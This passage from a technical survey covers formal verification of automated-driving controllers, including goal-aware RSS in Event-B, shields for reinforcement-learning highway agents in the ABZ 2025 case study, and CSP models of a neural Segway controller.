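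A car sometimes has to reach a particular place as well as avoid collisions. In Kobayashi and colleagues' example, a car in lane 1 has to stop at a given point on the shoulder, lane 3. One car is ahead of it in lane 1, and two are in lane 2. If the car follows only the plain distance rule, it can stay safely behind the car in front until it has driven past the stopping point.

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended RSS so that the proper response must also reach a goal. They split the manoeuvre into steps and work out the conditions backwards:

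| Step | Goal | Main conditions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stop at the target | On the shoulder, with enough room to brake |
| 3 | Move to the shoulder | In lane 2, no faster than the car ahead and at a safe distance from it, with enough room to brake for the target |
| 2 | Move to lane 2 | Those of step 3, adapted to lane 1, and a safe distance from the car ahead in lane 1 |
| 1 | Match speed with a gap in lane 2 | Enough time and space to reach one of the gaps |

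Each step must end in a state from which the next can begin. Step 3 must therefore already account for the room to brake that step 4 needs, even though the car has not yet reached the shoulder. The first step has several proper responses, such as accelerating to merge in front of a car or slowing down to merge behind it.

According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), the rules for a complex scenario take a few weeks to derive. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the approach to intersections. The derivation shows only that the baseline controller's manoeuvre is safe from the right starting point. The Event-B study adds a proof that the decision module will hand over at such a point.

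### Three layers for the last step

Kobayashi and colleagues give each step its own chain of three Event-B models. The chain for step 4 is the simplest, because it involves only the car and its target. With simplified notation, the first model is:

```
invariant   target − x ≥ v² / 2β_min

run    for any new_x, new_v
       when  target − new_x ≥ new_v² / 2β_min
             and engine and brakes can produce new_x and new_v
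       then  x := new_x,  v := new_v
```

At 20 m/s and with β_min = 4 m/s², the invariant requires 50 metres to the target. The invariant is trivial to prove because the guard imposes the same condition on the new values. As in the train model with a region of permitted states, the difficult part is showing that real controllers satisfy the guard.

The second model introduces the two controllers and the decision module. The switching condition enters at this point:

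```
invariant   planner in control ⇒ safe after 1 more cycle at full acceleration

planner → planner     when  safe after 2 more cycles at full acceleration
planner → baseline    when  not certainly safe after 2 more cycles
baseline → planner    when  safe after 2 more cycles at full acceleration
```

A fourth event keeps the baseline controller in charge. "Safe" means that the invariant of the first model would still hold.

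The decision module looks two cycles ahead because a switch takes effect only after the current cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of a = 3 m/s². The car needs 53.5 metres to be safe after one cycle of full acceleration and 57.1 metres to be safe after two. With 55 metres left, the planner's command runs for one more cycle, and the baseline controller takes over while the car still has enough distance to be safe.

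If the module checked only one cycle ahead, it would leave the planner in control at 54 metres. It would detect the danger in the next cycle, but the planner's command for that cycle would still run. The baseline controller could then take over with only 50 metres left, when the car needs 53 metres to stop. Kobayashi and colleagues found the two-cycle condition by trying to discharge the proof obligations, much as Abrial found the guards for his press.

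The third model fills in what the baseline controller does. It cruises at constant speed and then brakes at β_min, timed so that the car stops at the target. At 20 m/s with 90 metres left, it cruises for 2 seconds and brakes for 5. If c is the number of cruising cycles left and speed is in metres per cycle, the obligation for one cycle of cruising is roughly

```
target − x = v·c + v²/2β_min,   c ≥ 1   ⊢   target − (x + v) ≥ v²/2β_min
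```

After the cycle, the remaining distance is v·(c − 1) plus the braking distance. Since c is at least 1, the car can still stop. The refinement again strengthens the guard, replacing the abstract event's requirement that the car remain able to stop with an actual movement.

### What carries over to the other steps

Step 3 adds the car ahead in lane 2 and a clock for the lane change. The invariant now also includes an RSS distance, without the response-time terms:

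```
d = max(0,  v_r²/(2β_min) − v_f²/(2β_max))
```

For two cars at 30 m/s this gives only 56 metres, but the look-ahead accounts for the missing terms. It calculates how far the car could travel and what speed it could reach before the baseline controller takes over, as the terms with ρ do in the original formula.

The team chose not to reuse models or proofs between steps, because the safety conditions and the relevant cars differ each time. They reused the order of refinement, from the whole car to the switching and then to the manoeuvre. Step 2 resembles step 3 but has another car to watch. Step 1 has four proper responses, which the team modelled as a single sequence of accelerating, cruising and braking with variable durations. The model also needs a variable that records which response the baseline controller last chose.

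Rodin's automatic provers discharged none of the proof obligations, so the team proved them all by hand. They do not report how many there were. They blame the Event-B extension that provides real numbers, which Rodin's provers handle poorly. But Rodin automatically proved most of the obligations for Stankaitis's train models, which also use real numbers, so the choice of theories and solvers probably matters too. Entirely manual proof is a serious drawback because the method needs a new chain of models for every traffic situation.

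### The theorem and its assumptions

In words, the result is this: if one of the steps begins with its conditions satisfied, then in every later cycle the car is still able to complete that step safely, whichever controller is active and whatever the planner chooses within the limits below. It depends on the following assumptions:

- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds of its own car, the other cars and the target.
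- The car never accelerates by more than a, and its brakes always deliver β_min, including on a wet road.
- The other cars keep a constant speed. The plain distance rule needs only the weaker assumption that a car ahead brakes no harder than β_max.
- Other drivers keep to the rules, so nobody cuts in recklessly or drives into the car from behind.
- The decision module runs in every cycle, and the baseline controller takes over by the next one.
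- A lane change takes a fixed, known time.
- The planner keeps to the speed limit.

The last assumption still restricts the planner. Its events no longer contain the guard about stopping distance, but they do contain the one that keeps the speed below the legal maximum. A simple speed limiter between the planner and the engine would make this assumption true, whereas no real sensor can measure positions exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues leave perception errors out of the model and suggest adding a safety margin for them.

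The invariants also guarantee less than the name "goal-aware" suggests. They ensure that the car can still stop at the target, but not that it does. If the planner parks the car 200 metres short and leaves it there, the invariant for step 4 holds forever and the decision module never intervenes. The proof in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses a different logic but has the same limit. It shows that, with a black-box planner in the loop, the manoeuvre ends at the target if it ends, but not that it ends.

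### When the other cars change speed

Cars on a motorway rarely hold a constant speed, so Eberhart and colleagues put a second baseline controller beneath the first. While the other cars keep their speed, the goal-aware controller guarantees both safety and the stop on the shoulder. If one of them accelerates or brakes, plain RSS takes over, and the car keeps its guarantee against collisions but loses its guarantee of reaching the shoulder. Control can return to the goal-aware controller when the disturbance is over. The proof still assumes that nobody hits the car from behind.

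They tested the design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda, which generates many short candidate paths and picks the best by a cost function. There were no collisions, and the car reached the shoulder in every run where the other cars did not brake. In one run, the car started at 14 m/s among cars doing 10 m/s, with the target 180 metres ahead. The goal-aware controller had begun to accelerate to merge in front of another car when a car further ahead in lane 2 braked for half a second. Plain RSS slowed the car, and the goal-aware controller then resumed the same plan. In another run, the target was 120 metres ahead and the braking lasted two seconds. The original plan was no longer safe, so the car merged behind instead.

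These runs confirm that the switching works as designed. They don't test the assumptions, since a simulator reports exact positions and its brakes always work.

### Whether the distances are too long

Critics commonly object that RSS makes cars too cautious for real traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical scenarios for testing self-driving software, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. It says this is desirable for safety guarantees but hinders the search for dangerous situations. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the rule to air taxis and notes that it guarantees safety but not traffic flow. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reviews several attempts to make RSS less cautious, at least one of which works only for following another car.

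The Mobileye researchers who devised RSS anticipated the objection in their 2017 paper, which requires the rules to be useful as well as sound and rejects the idea that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. In *Vision Zero*, a later proposal for cars with human drivers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) argue that existing emergency brakes are not cautious enough. A system that brakes two seconds before a predicted collision would allow a gap of 3 centimetres at 36 km/h if the car in front was almost as fast. They propose braking earlier and more gently, and estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, whereas existing systems prevent 64% of those with injuries. The 99% figure is an assumption about how rarely the system fails.

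*Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023) argues that a car with a proof can be bold rather than "conservative and boring". Its slides show two simulated attempts to pull over. In the first, the planner alone cut in dangerously, plain RSS kept the car safe but never reached the shoulder, and goal-aware RSS reached it by braking and merging behind. In the second, all three versions arrived safely, but the goal-aware one was faster because it accelerated and merged in front. The method's developers chose these two runs, which show that a proved controller can be bold but not how it would affect a busy road.

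Judging from the formula, much of the dispute seems to be about parameters. The distances below are all for two cars at 30 m/s with β_max = 8 m/s². Hasuo's introduction to RSS quotes the values in the third row from a study of recorded driving.

| ρ | a | β_min | Distance | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 s |
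| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 31 m | 1.0 s |

Many drivers learn to leave a gap of about two seconds. The gap in the first row is much longer, and other drivers would probably keep moving into it, forcing the car to brake again each time. The gap in the last row is shorter than most driving instructors recommend. It is just as well proved, but it requires a car that can always brake at 6 m/s², which rules out snow, and passengers and following drivers who can tolerate braking that hard.

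*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other road users will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from their recorded movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. If a decision module took its β_max from such data, the distances would fit local traffic better. But the proof would depend on an estimate, and it would not cover a driver who braked harder than anyone in the recordings.

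## A highway driver trained by reinforcement learning

The ABZ conference set train separation as its modelling problem in 2018 and a self-driving car in 2025. For the 2025 problem, Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk supplied a written specification, a highway simulator called highway-env and several neural networks trained to drive in it. The main requirement is that the controlled car never collides with another vehicle.

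In the simulator, all cars drive in the same direction on one or more lanes. In every cycle, usually once a second, the controlled car chooses to go faster, go slower, carry on or change lanes. Other cars may speed up or brake at any time between its decisions. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues inspected and tested the simulator and established that the controlled car can observe only the four nearest cars ahead, up to 200 metres away.

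Their answer to the problem corrects the network's decisions with a small set of rules. Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, check each decision by a short search while the car is driving. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove a theorem about the cars' motion and then compare the network with it. A B model that restricts the network's choices is older than the problem and helped to inspire it. Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, describes this model and its successor. Only one of the four approaches uses refinement:

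| Team | Formal model | Established in advance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu | Driving actions with guards, in B | Nothing about collisions | Simulation |
| Bombarda and colleagues | Rules for correcting actions | The rules select the intended action | Model checking and simulation |
| Tran and colleagues | Motion of the cars, updated in every cycle | Nothing, since the search takes place on the road | Model checking and simulation |
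| Prebet and colleagues | Controllers and continuous motion | No collision between two cars on one lane, for unlimited time | Proof, including refinement, and simulation |

### How the agents learned to drive

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials, it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The highway agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action in the current situation. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

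Vu trained the first agent for 20,000 steps, or about 15 minutes, with the simulator's default rewards. It earned up to 0.5 points per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane, and lost 1 point for a collision. Vu's discount factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, so a collision ten steps ahead weighs 0.9⁹, or 39%, as much as an immediate one. This agent crashed in more than half of its one-minute runs. Vu then trained a second agent with twice the penalty for collisions and twice the reward for the right-hand lane, and it crashed in about a fifth of its runs.

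Raising the penalty further might have helped, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, points out that penalties do not guarantee safety, even after training. The ABZ problem also includes adversarial agents, which earn rewards for collisions. These agents are a hard test for a shield, a program that blocks or replaces a controller's unsafe actions.

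### Which actions count as safe

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield computes the safe actions and the agent picks one of them. In post-shielding, the agent picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe.

Either design needs a definition of "safe" that looks more than one step ahead. A car that accelerates towards a stationary queue may not hit it for another five seconds, but after one second it may be too late to brake. If the model has finitely many states, a program can find the safe ones by working backwards from the crash states. It lists the crash states, then keeps adding states from which the environment can force a move into a listed state, whatever the agent does, until the list stops growing. The remaining states are safe because the agent always has an action that keeps it off the list, and the shield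 allows only such actions. An agent that starts in a safe state will then never crash, as long as the environment does nothing that the model excludes.

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle models with billions of states. They can also work with probabilities when absolute safety is impossible, for instance because a sensor may fail. An action then counts as safe if the agent could still keep the risk of a crash below some limit afterwards. However, the total risk can exceed that limit, because the shield assumes at every step that the agent will be careful from then on. Suppose the limit is 10% and a risky action leads to a crash 6% of the time. The shield allows the action each time, and after four such actions the total risk is about 22%.

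### Guards chosen by hand

The shield that Vu developed with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel uses the guards of a B model for pre-shielding. In simplified form, they are:

```
FASTER       when  no car is less than 40 m ahead
IDLE         when  no car is less than 30 m ahead
LANE_LEFT    when  no car on the left is within 10 m,
                   or slower and up to 30 m ahead,
                   or faster and up to 20 m behind
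LANE_RIGHT   likewise for the right
SLOWER       unless a car is less than 10 m ahead and a lane change is possible
```

In every cycle, ProB copies the observed positions and speeds into the model and evaluates the guards. The agent receives the list of enabled actions and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. The model also specifies the expected effect of each action. After FASTER, for example, the speed must not have dropped by more than 0.05 m/s. ProB can therefore detect some cases where the simulator behaves differently from the model.

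In the gate example, a failed proof supplied the missing guard. Here the team chose the distances by judgement, with no proof that they prevent collisions, and measured the effect in 1,000 runs per setting:

| | First agent | First agent with shield | Second agent | Second agent with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 45.4% | 91.8% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
| Runs that always kept a minimum distance | 6.4% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 70.5% |
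| Average speed | 23.4 m/s | 21.5 m/s | 21.1 m/s | 20.9 m/s |
| Average distance driven | 876 m | 1,213 m | 1,117 m | 1,238 m |

The shielded agents drove more slowly but got further, because fewer of their runs ended in a crash.

In almost all of the second agent's remaining crashes, the car was already performing SLOWER. The simulator offered only three target speeds, 20, 25 and 30 m/s. At 20 m/s the command had no further effect, and the car ran into a slower vehicle. Reducing the minimum to 19 m/s did not solve the problem, because the car then sometimes fell behind all the traffic and drove on an empty road. In one run, the car and another vehicle moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same moment.

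The fixed distances were another weakness, since the safe gap depends on both cars' speeds. Suppose both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and the rear car takes one second to respond. If both are travelling at 25 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of 25 metres to hold its speed safely, so the 30 metres in the guard for IDLE are enough. If the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the gap needed is 30 + 90 − 40 = 80 metres.

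### The same shield with calculated distances

Leuschel later replaced the fixed distances with the RSS formula, which takes the speeds into account. Vu retrained both agents with target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and added an adversarial one that earned points for speed, lane changes and collisions. These are the percentages of runs without a collision, again out of 1,000 runs each:

| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
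|---|---|---|---|
| Default collision penalty | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher collision penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

For the two ordinary agents, most of the improvement over the earlier experiment came from retraining. Their results are too similar to show which shield is better, as Vu acknowledges, but the shields' results differ greatly with the adversarial agent. The RSS shield slowed the ordinary agents very little. The agent with the default penalty averaged 20.8 m/s with the shield and 21.0 m/s without it.

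The adversarial agent's remaining crashes mostly happened at top speed, apparently because the car could not see far enough to stop in time. Vu writes that the braking distance was less than the perception distance, but must mean the reverse, since a car that can see further than its braking distance is not in danger. At 40 m/s, with a response time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 40 + 160 = 200 metres to stop, which is the limit of what it can observe.

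Vu presents these figures as validation, not as a complete proof. The team improved the shield by simulating many runs, replaying the crashes and changing the guards until the fatal action was no longer possible. In one replay from the earlier experiment, the agent had moved to the middle lane at high speed and hit the car in front. With the shield on, LANE_LEFT was disabled at that point. This procedure is good at removing crashes that occur in simulation, but it cannot find any others.

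### Correcting the agent's choice

Bombarda and colleagues chose post-shielding. They wrote their rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for abstract state machines, which describe a system by conditional updates to its state. On a single lane, the rules amount to this:

```
if gap ≤ RSS distance                        then action := SLOWER
if gap is far above the RSS distance         then action := FASTER
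otherwise                                    keep the agent's action
```

On three lanes, another rule moves the car into the lane on its right if that lane is free, and this takes priority over braking. "Free" means the car would detect no vehicle ahead of it there. The rule does not account for vehicles approaching from behind, which the agent cannot observe.

Before the driving tests, the team used the model checker nuXmv to verify statements such as "if the gap is at most the RSS distance, the next action is SLOWER". This almost restates the rule. The check can catch rules that contradict each other, but it does not show that braking prevents a collision, because the model takes the gap as an input and does not describe how the cars move.

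The tests comprised 24 settings, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds in each. Without the rules, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with one of 800 runs with them. Without the rules, the adversarial agents crashed in all 200 of their runs, while the ordinary agents crashed in ten of 100 runs on three lanes and in none on a single lane. With the rules, the ordinary agents had no crashes.

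The one remaining crash involved the adversarial agent on three lanes, deciding once per second. The four nearest cars ahead can all be in other lanes, so the agent may not see the next car in its own lane. In this run, that car came into view only while the agent was overtaking another vehicle, and by then a one-second response was too slow. The team repeated the setting with two decisions per second and had no crashes in 100 runs. Faster decisions probably help, but there were too few runs to show it. At the slower setting's 2% crash rate, there would still be a 13% chance of no crashes in 100 runs.

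### A parked car does not crash

Bombarda and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule. It brakes unless the gap would be sufficient in the worst case, with the controlled car at top speed and the car ahead standing still. The average distances on a single lane, with one decision per second, were:

| Rules | Ordinary agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, then a crash |
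| Brake below the worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| Brake below the RSS distance | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| Brake below the RSS distance, speed up if far above it | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

Under the most cautious rule, the ordinary agent covered 80 metres in 100 seconds. With a top speed of 40 m/s, a one-second response, and 5 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, the worst-case stopping distance is 40 + 2.5 + 202.5 = 245 metres. The car can see only 200 metres ahead, so it brakes for every vehicle in sight. Once those vehicles have driven out of view, the rules no longer apply, but the ordinary agent drives badly on an empty road and slows to a stop on its own. The adversarial agent speeds up again as soon as the road looks clear, so it got much further.

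A stationary car satisfies the no-collision requirement, just as the CSP process STOP refines every specification in the traces model. The rule for speeding up solves this problem but leaves less of the driving to the agent. With it, the rules overrode about 40% of the ordinary agent's decisions.

### Two seconds to a collision

The agent used by Tran and colleagues ranks its possible actions from best to worst. A model checker takes each action in turn, starting with the best, and searches for a way the action could violate the safety requirement before the next decision. The car performs the first action for which the search finds no violation. The search starts from the current traffic situation and covers only one cycle, so it avoids the huge number of states of a complete check.

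The requirement is that the time to collision with any other car never falls below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The two-second threshold follows a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings. In tests on a single lane and on three lanes, the shield effectively prevented collisions, with minor losses in driving efficiency.

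The search is exact, but a requirement of this kind does not guarantee that the car can still stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 12.5 metres apart, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. The front car then brakes for one second while the rear car holds its speed. The gap is now 10 metres and the speeds differ by 5 m/s, so the time to collision is exactly two seconds and the requirement still holds. If both cars brake equally hard from then on, the difference in speed stays at 5 m/s and they collide two seconds later.

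Tran and colleagues justify the short search by arguing that the car only needs to be safe until its next decision. That is true only if, in every state that meets the requirement, the car has an action that keeps the requirement satisfied. The backward calculation of safe states guarantees such an action, and so does the RSS distance under its own assumptions, but a two-second limit does not.

### A proof about moving cars

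Prebet and colleagues needed a condition that does have this property, and a proof that it does. They worked in differential dynamic logic, whose programs can contain differential equations. The main constructs are:

```
x := e          set x to the value of e
x := *          set x to any value
?P              continue only if P is true
x′ = e & P      let x change at rate e for any length of time while P is true
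α ; β           run α, then β
α ∪ β           run one of the two
α*              run α any number of times
```

The formula [α] P means that P is true after every possible run of program α. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for such formulas. Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a car at position p whose controller sets the velocity v directly and must keep p above zero. The controller acts at least every T seconds:

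```
T > 0 ∧ p > 0  →
   [ ( v := *;  ?(p + T·v > 0);
       t := 0;  p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T )* ]  p > 0
```

The controller may choose any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after T seconds. The car then moves for at most that long. Its position stays between p and p + T·v, which are both positive, so p > 0 still holds at the end of the round. The star in the formula means that the round can repeat any number of times, and by induction p > 0 holds after every repetition, however long the journey lasts.

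The highway model has the same structure. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits, as often as it likes. The controlled car has to decide at least every T seconds, but not at regular intervals. If it is behind the other car and chooses acceleration a, its choice passes the safety check if

```
gap  >  v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2β_min) − v_f²/(2β_max)
```

Otherwise it must brake by at least β_min. The model has separate cases for a choice that already brakes this hard and for a car that will stop before its next decision. The formula is the RSS distance with the chosen acceleration in place of the largest possible one, which makes it more permissive. For two cars at 30 m/s, with T = 1 s, β_min = 4 and β_max = 8 m/s², the required gaps are:

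| Choice | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 111 m |
| Hold the speed | 86 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 56 m |

With a gap of 90 metres, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate.

The theorem states that if the initial gap is long enough for the controlled car to brake safely, the two cars never collide. The invariant in its proof replaces T with the time left until the next decision, so it also holds between decisions. A second theorem covers the case where the controlled car is in front. The worst case is then a follower that accelerates as hard as it can, and the controlled car has to speed up to escape, although RSS would make the follower responsible for keeping its distance. The model contains only one other car, so it does not cover traffic both in front and behind, where escaping from one vehicle could mean running into the other.

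### From the proved controller to a network's outputs

The proved controller chooses an acceleration, whereas the network for the single lane produces three numbers, one each for braking, carrying on and accelerating, and the largest one determines the action. Prebet and colleagues bridged this difference by refinement, which differential dynamic logic can express as a formula. If α and β are programs, α ≤ β means that α can reach only states that β can reach too. The new controller is roughly:

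```
y₁, y₂, y₃ := *
if y₁ is largest    choose a braking rate of at least β_min
if y₂ is largest    a := 0
if y₃ is largest    choose an acceleration
continue only if a passes the safety check or is the prescribed escape
```

They proved that the highway model with this controller refines the original model, apart from the three new variables. The collision theorem therefore also holds for the refined model without a new proof about the cars' motion, just as the refined gate needed no new proof of the original safety property.

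The proof treats the three outputs as arbitrary numbers, so the result applies to any network with three outputs. It does not show that any particular network is safe, because it relies on a check in the controller's last line that discards unsafe choices, and a trained network has no such check. To use the theorem, engineers must either add this check to the car as a shield or show that the network's choices would always pass it.

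A technique called ModelPlex helps with both. It turns the controller model into a formula about the current state and the network's outputs. If the formula is true, the theorem covers the network's choice. Prebet and colleagues built two shields from this formula. The first replaces an unsafe action with braking. They call it a monitor, although it changes the system's actions. The second picks the action the network ranks highest among those that satisfy the formula.

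They tested both in ordinary simulated traffic and behind a car that performs an emergency stop. In the second case, the controlled car could brake only at the lowest rate that the specification guarantees. Each entry is based on 1,000 runs. Their conference slides give the crash rates for ordinary traffic:

| Traffic | Network alone | Unsafe actions replaced by braking | Best-ranked safe action |
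|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stop: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

Either shield reduced the number of crashes behind a braking car from 996 to none. The second also did not worsen performance in ordinary traffic. Every run began in a state from which the theorem guarantees that the car can avoid a collision, so the unshielded network could have avoided all 996 crashes by braking in time. The same network appeared perfectly safe when tested only in ordinary traffic.

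### No crashes in 1,000 runs, and 11,059 unsafe regions

A network that passes the safety check in every state allowed by the invariant does not need a shield. The verification tool NCubeV can find all the inputs for which a network fails the check and list them as regions. For the first network, it took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes behind a braking car.

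Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network to correct the weaknesses of the first. In each cycle, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the training runs began in states where a crash was avoidable. The new network had two layers of 16 neurons each, down from 256 per layer in the first, because verification effort grows exponentially with network size. It did not crash in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car.

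NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. The team ran simulations from a representative input in each region. The car crashed from 8,713 of these inputs when the car ahead braked, and from 4,852 in ordinary traffic. The number of regions can't be compared with the first network's, because the first check involved two cars and the second up to five.

The two results do not contradict each other. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs produce no crash, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of runs that start in the same way would crash. The simulator seems to choose its starting positions from a small part of those the specification allows, whereas NCubeV checks every state that satisfies the invariant, however rare. The number of regions does not indicate how often a car would enter one. The verification result still settles whether the network may drive without a shield,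 because the requirement allows no exceptions.

### When the simulator disagrees with the model

The theorem did not apply to the networks supplied with the ABZ problem, because their "brake" command, SLOWER, did not always slow the car. According to the written specification, SLOWER reduces the car's speed. In the simulator's supplied configuration, it lowers a target speed by one step, and another program then adjusts the car's speed to the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, SLOWER changes the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. FASTER can likewise make the car brake.

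Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands, then trained new networks and verified those instead of the ones they had received. Bombarda and colleagues kept the supplied agents, so SLOWER in their rules presumably didn't always make the car brake either. Vu's crashes at 20 m/s had a related cause, since SLOWER was available but there was no lower target speed.

The simulated traffic also differed from the formal model. The theorem covers the case where the car ahead brakes as hard as it can at any moment. In the simulator, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers devised to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard enough for the agent to encounter an emergency stop during training. The agent also learns that its own brakes always work at full strength, although the specification guarantees only a lower rate of deceleration.

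These differences affected the shield that picks the best-ranked safe action. Originally, it was designed to intervene only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. The team relaxed the condition, so the shield now checks only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the shield's speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The absence of crashes in those tests is therefore partly an experimental result, not just a consequence of the theorem.

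Some simulated crashes could not have happened to real cars. While testing the second network, the team found 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car in which the controlled car crashed even though it performed an emergency stop in time. This seemed to refute the theorem. The cause was the simulator's method of calculating motion, which treats the speed as constant during each short time step. For a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², this gives the following stopping distances:

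```
exact                         20²/(2·5)  =  40.0 m
10 steps per second           40 + 1.0   =  41.0 m
100 steps per second          40 + 0.1   =  40.1 m
```

With an obstacle 40.5 metres ahead, the car stops in time according to the exact formula but crashes in a simulation with ten steps per second. Prebet and colleagues call such crashes "Euler crashes", after the calculation method. They no longer occurred when the team used finer steps, but in almost all of these cases the network's own choice still led to a crash, so the network was at fault.

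Another approach is to ask how large such discrepancies can become before a driver is no longer safe. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) does this for the ABZ problem with Stark, a tool for systems that operate under uncertainty. The paper disturbs the behaviour of the simulated highway and analyses how well a driving agent performs, using statistical model checking. This technique estimates from many random runs whether a property holds. It does not prove the property, but it also does not require the simulator to match an ideal model exactly.

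Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty, but note that this is not always justified. They could have kept the target-speed commands and built a different model around them. They decided against it because the ABZ problem came with a written description of what each command should do. They point out that other projects may not have one.

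## A balancing robot whose controller is replaced by a neural network

The refinement proof for the highway car treats the network's three outputs as arbitrary numbers, so the trained weights do not appear in it. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, includes the weights in the model. It describes a trained network as a CSP process and compares it with the conventional controller that the network replaces. The test case is a two-wheeled, Segway-type robot that falls over unless its software keeps correcting it.

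### Diagrams with a meaning in CSP

Roboticists often program with state machine diagrams that have no exact meaning. Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) designed RoboChart to give such diagrams an exact meaning. A RoboChart model, called a module, has a block for the hardware, which lists events such as sensor readings and operations such as setting a motor's speed. The module also has one or more controllers that run in parallel, each containing state machines. An arrow between two states can carry an event, a guard and an action. In the gas-detecting robot that Ye and colleagues use as an example, one arrow's guard requires the gas to be below a threshold, and its action sends another controller the direction to turn.

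A program called RoboTool translates the diagram into CSP. State machines and controllers become processes, and the lines between them become shared events. Messages to and from the hardware go through a buffer, because a physical robot keeps moving even when its software isn't ready to communicate.

### The Segway's angle controller

The robot measures its tilt, its rotation and the speed of its wheels. Its software contains three PID controllers, one each for tilt, speed and turning. Each adds three terms, proportional to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The tilt controller runs in every cycle and the other two less often. A state machine combines their results and sets the motors, or stops them if the robot has tilted too far to recover.

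Attala replaced only the tilt controller, whose formula is

```
angle output = P · error + D · rate
```

AnglePID, despite its name, has no term for the accumulated error, and a gyroscope supplies the rate, so the controller doesn't have to store anything from one cycle to the next. The method requires this because it covers only controllers that read all their inputs, produce all their outputs and start afresh each cycle. A full PID controller would qualify only if another component kept the running sum of the error and supplied it as an input.

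In the original model, the tilt calculation was part of a larger state machine. Attala first moved it into a separate controller and found that the old and new models refine each other, so the move didn't affect the rest of the robot.

### A network made of processes

In a feed-forward network, values pass through layers of neurons in one direction. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a number called the bias, and applies a function to the sum. Here the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training determines the weights and biases.

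The Segway's network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron, so training had to find only five numbers. All inputs and outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In simplified CSP, with rounded weights, the network is:

```
HIDDEN = error?x → rate?y → h!ReLU(1.228·x + 0.133·y + 0.125) → HIDDEN
OUTPUT = h?z → angle!ReLU(0.745·z − 0.108) → OUTPUT
```

Here `error?x` receives a value x on the channel `error`, and `h!v` sends the value v on the channel `h`. The two processes run in parallel and share `h`, which is hidden from the outside. One cycle might produce the trace ⟨error.0.6, rate.0.5, angle.0.584⟩.

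Attala's full version divides the network into smaller processes. Each connection between neurons is a process that applies one weight, and each neuron has another process that adds up the results. All the neurons in a layer work in parallel, and the inputs may arrive in any order. The same definitions describe a network of any width and depth. For a range of network sizes, FDR confirmed that the order of internal calculations does not affect the outputs, so the proofs can use a simpler version that computes one neuron after another.

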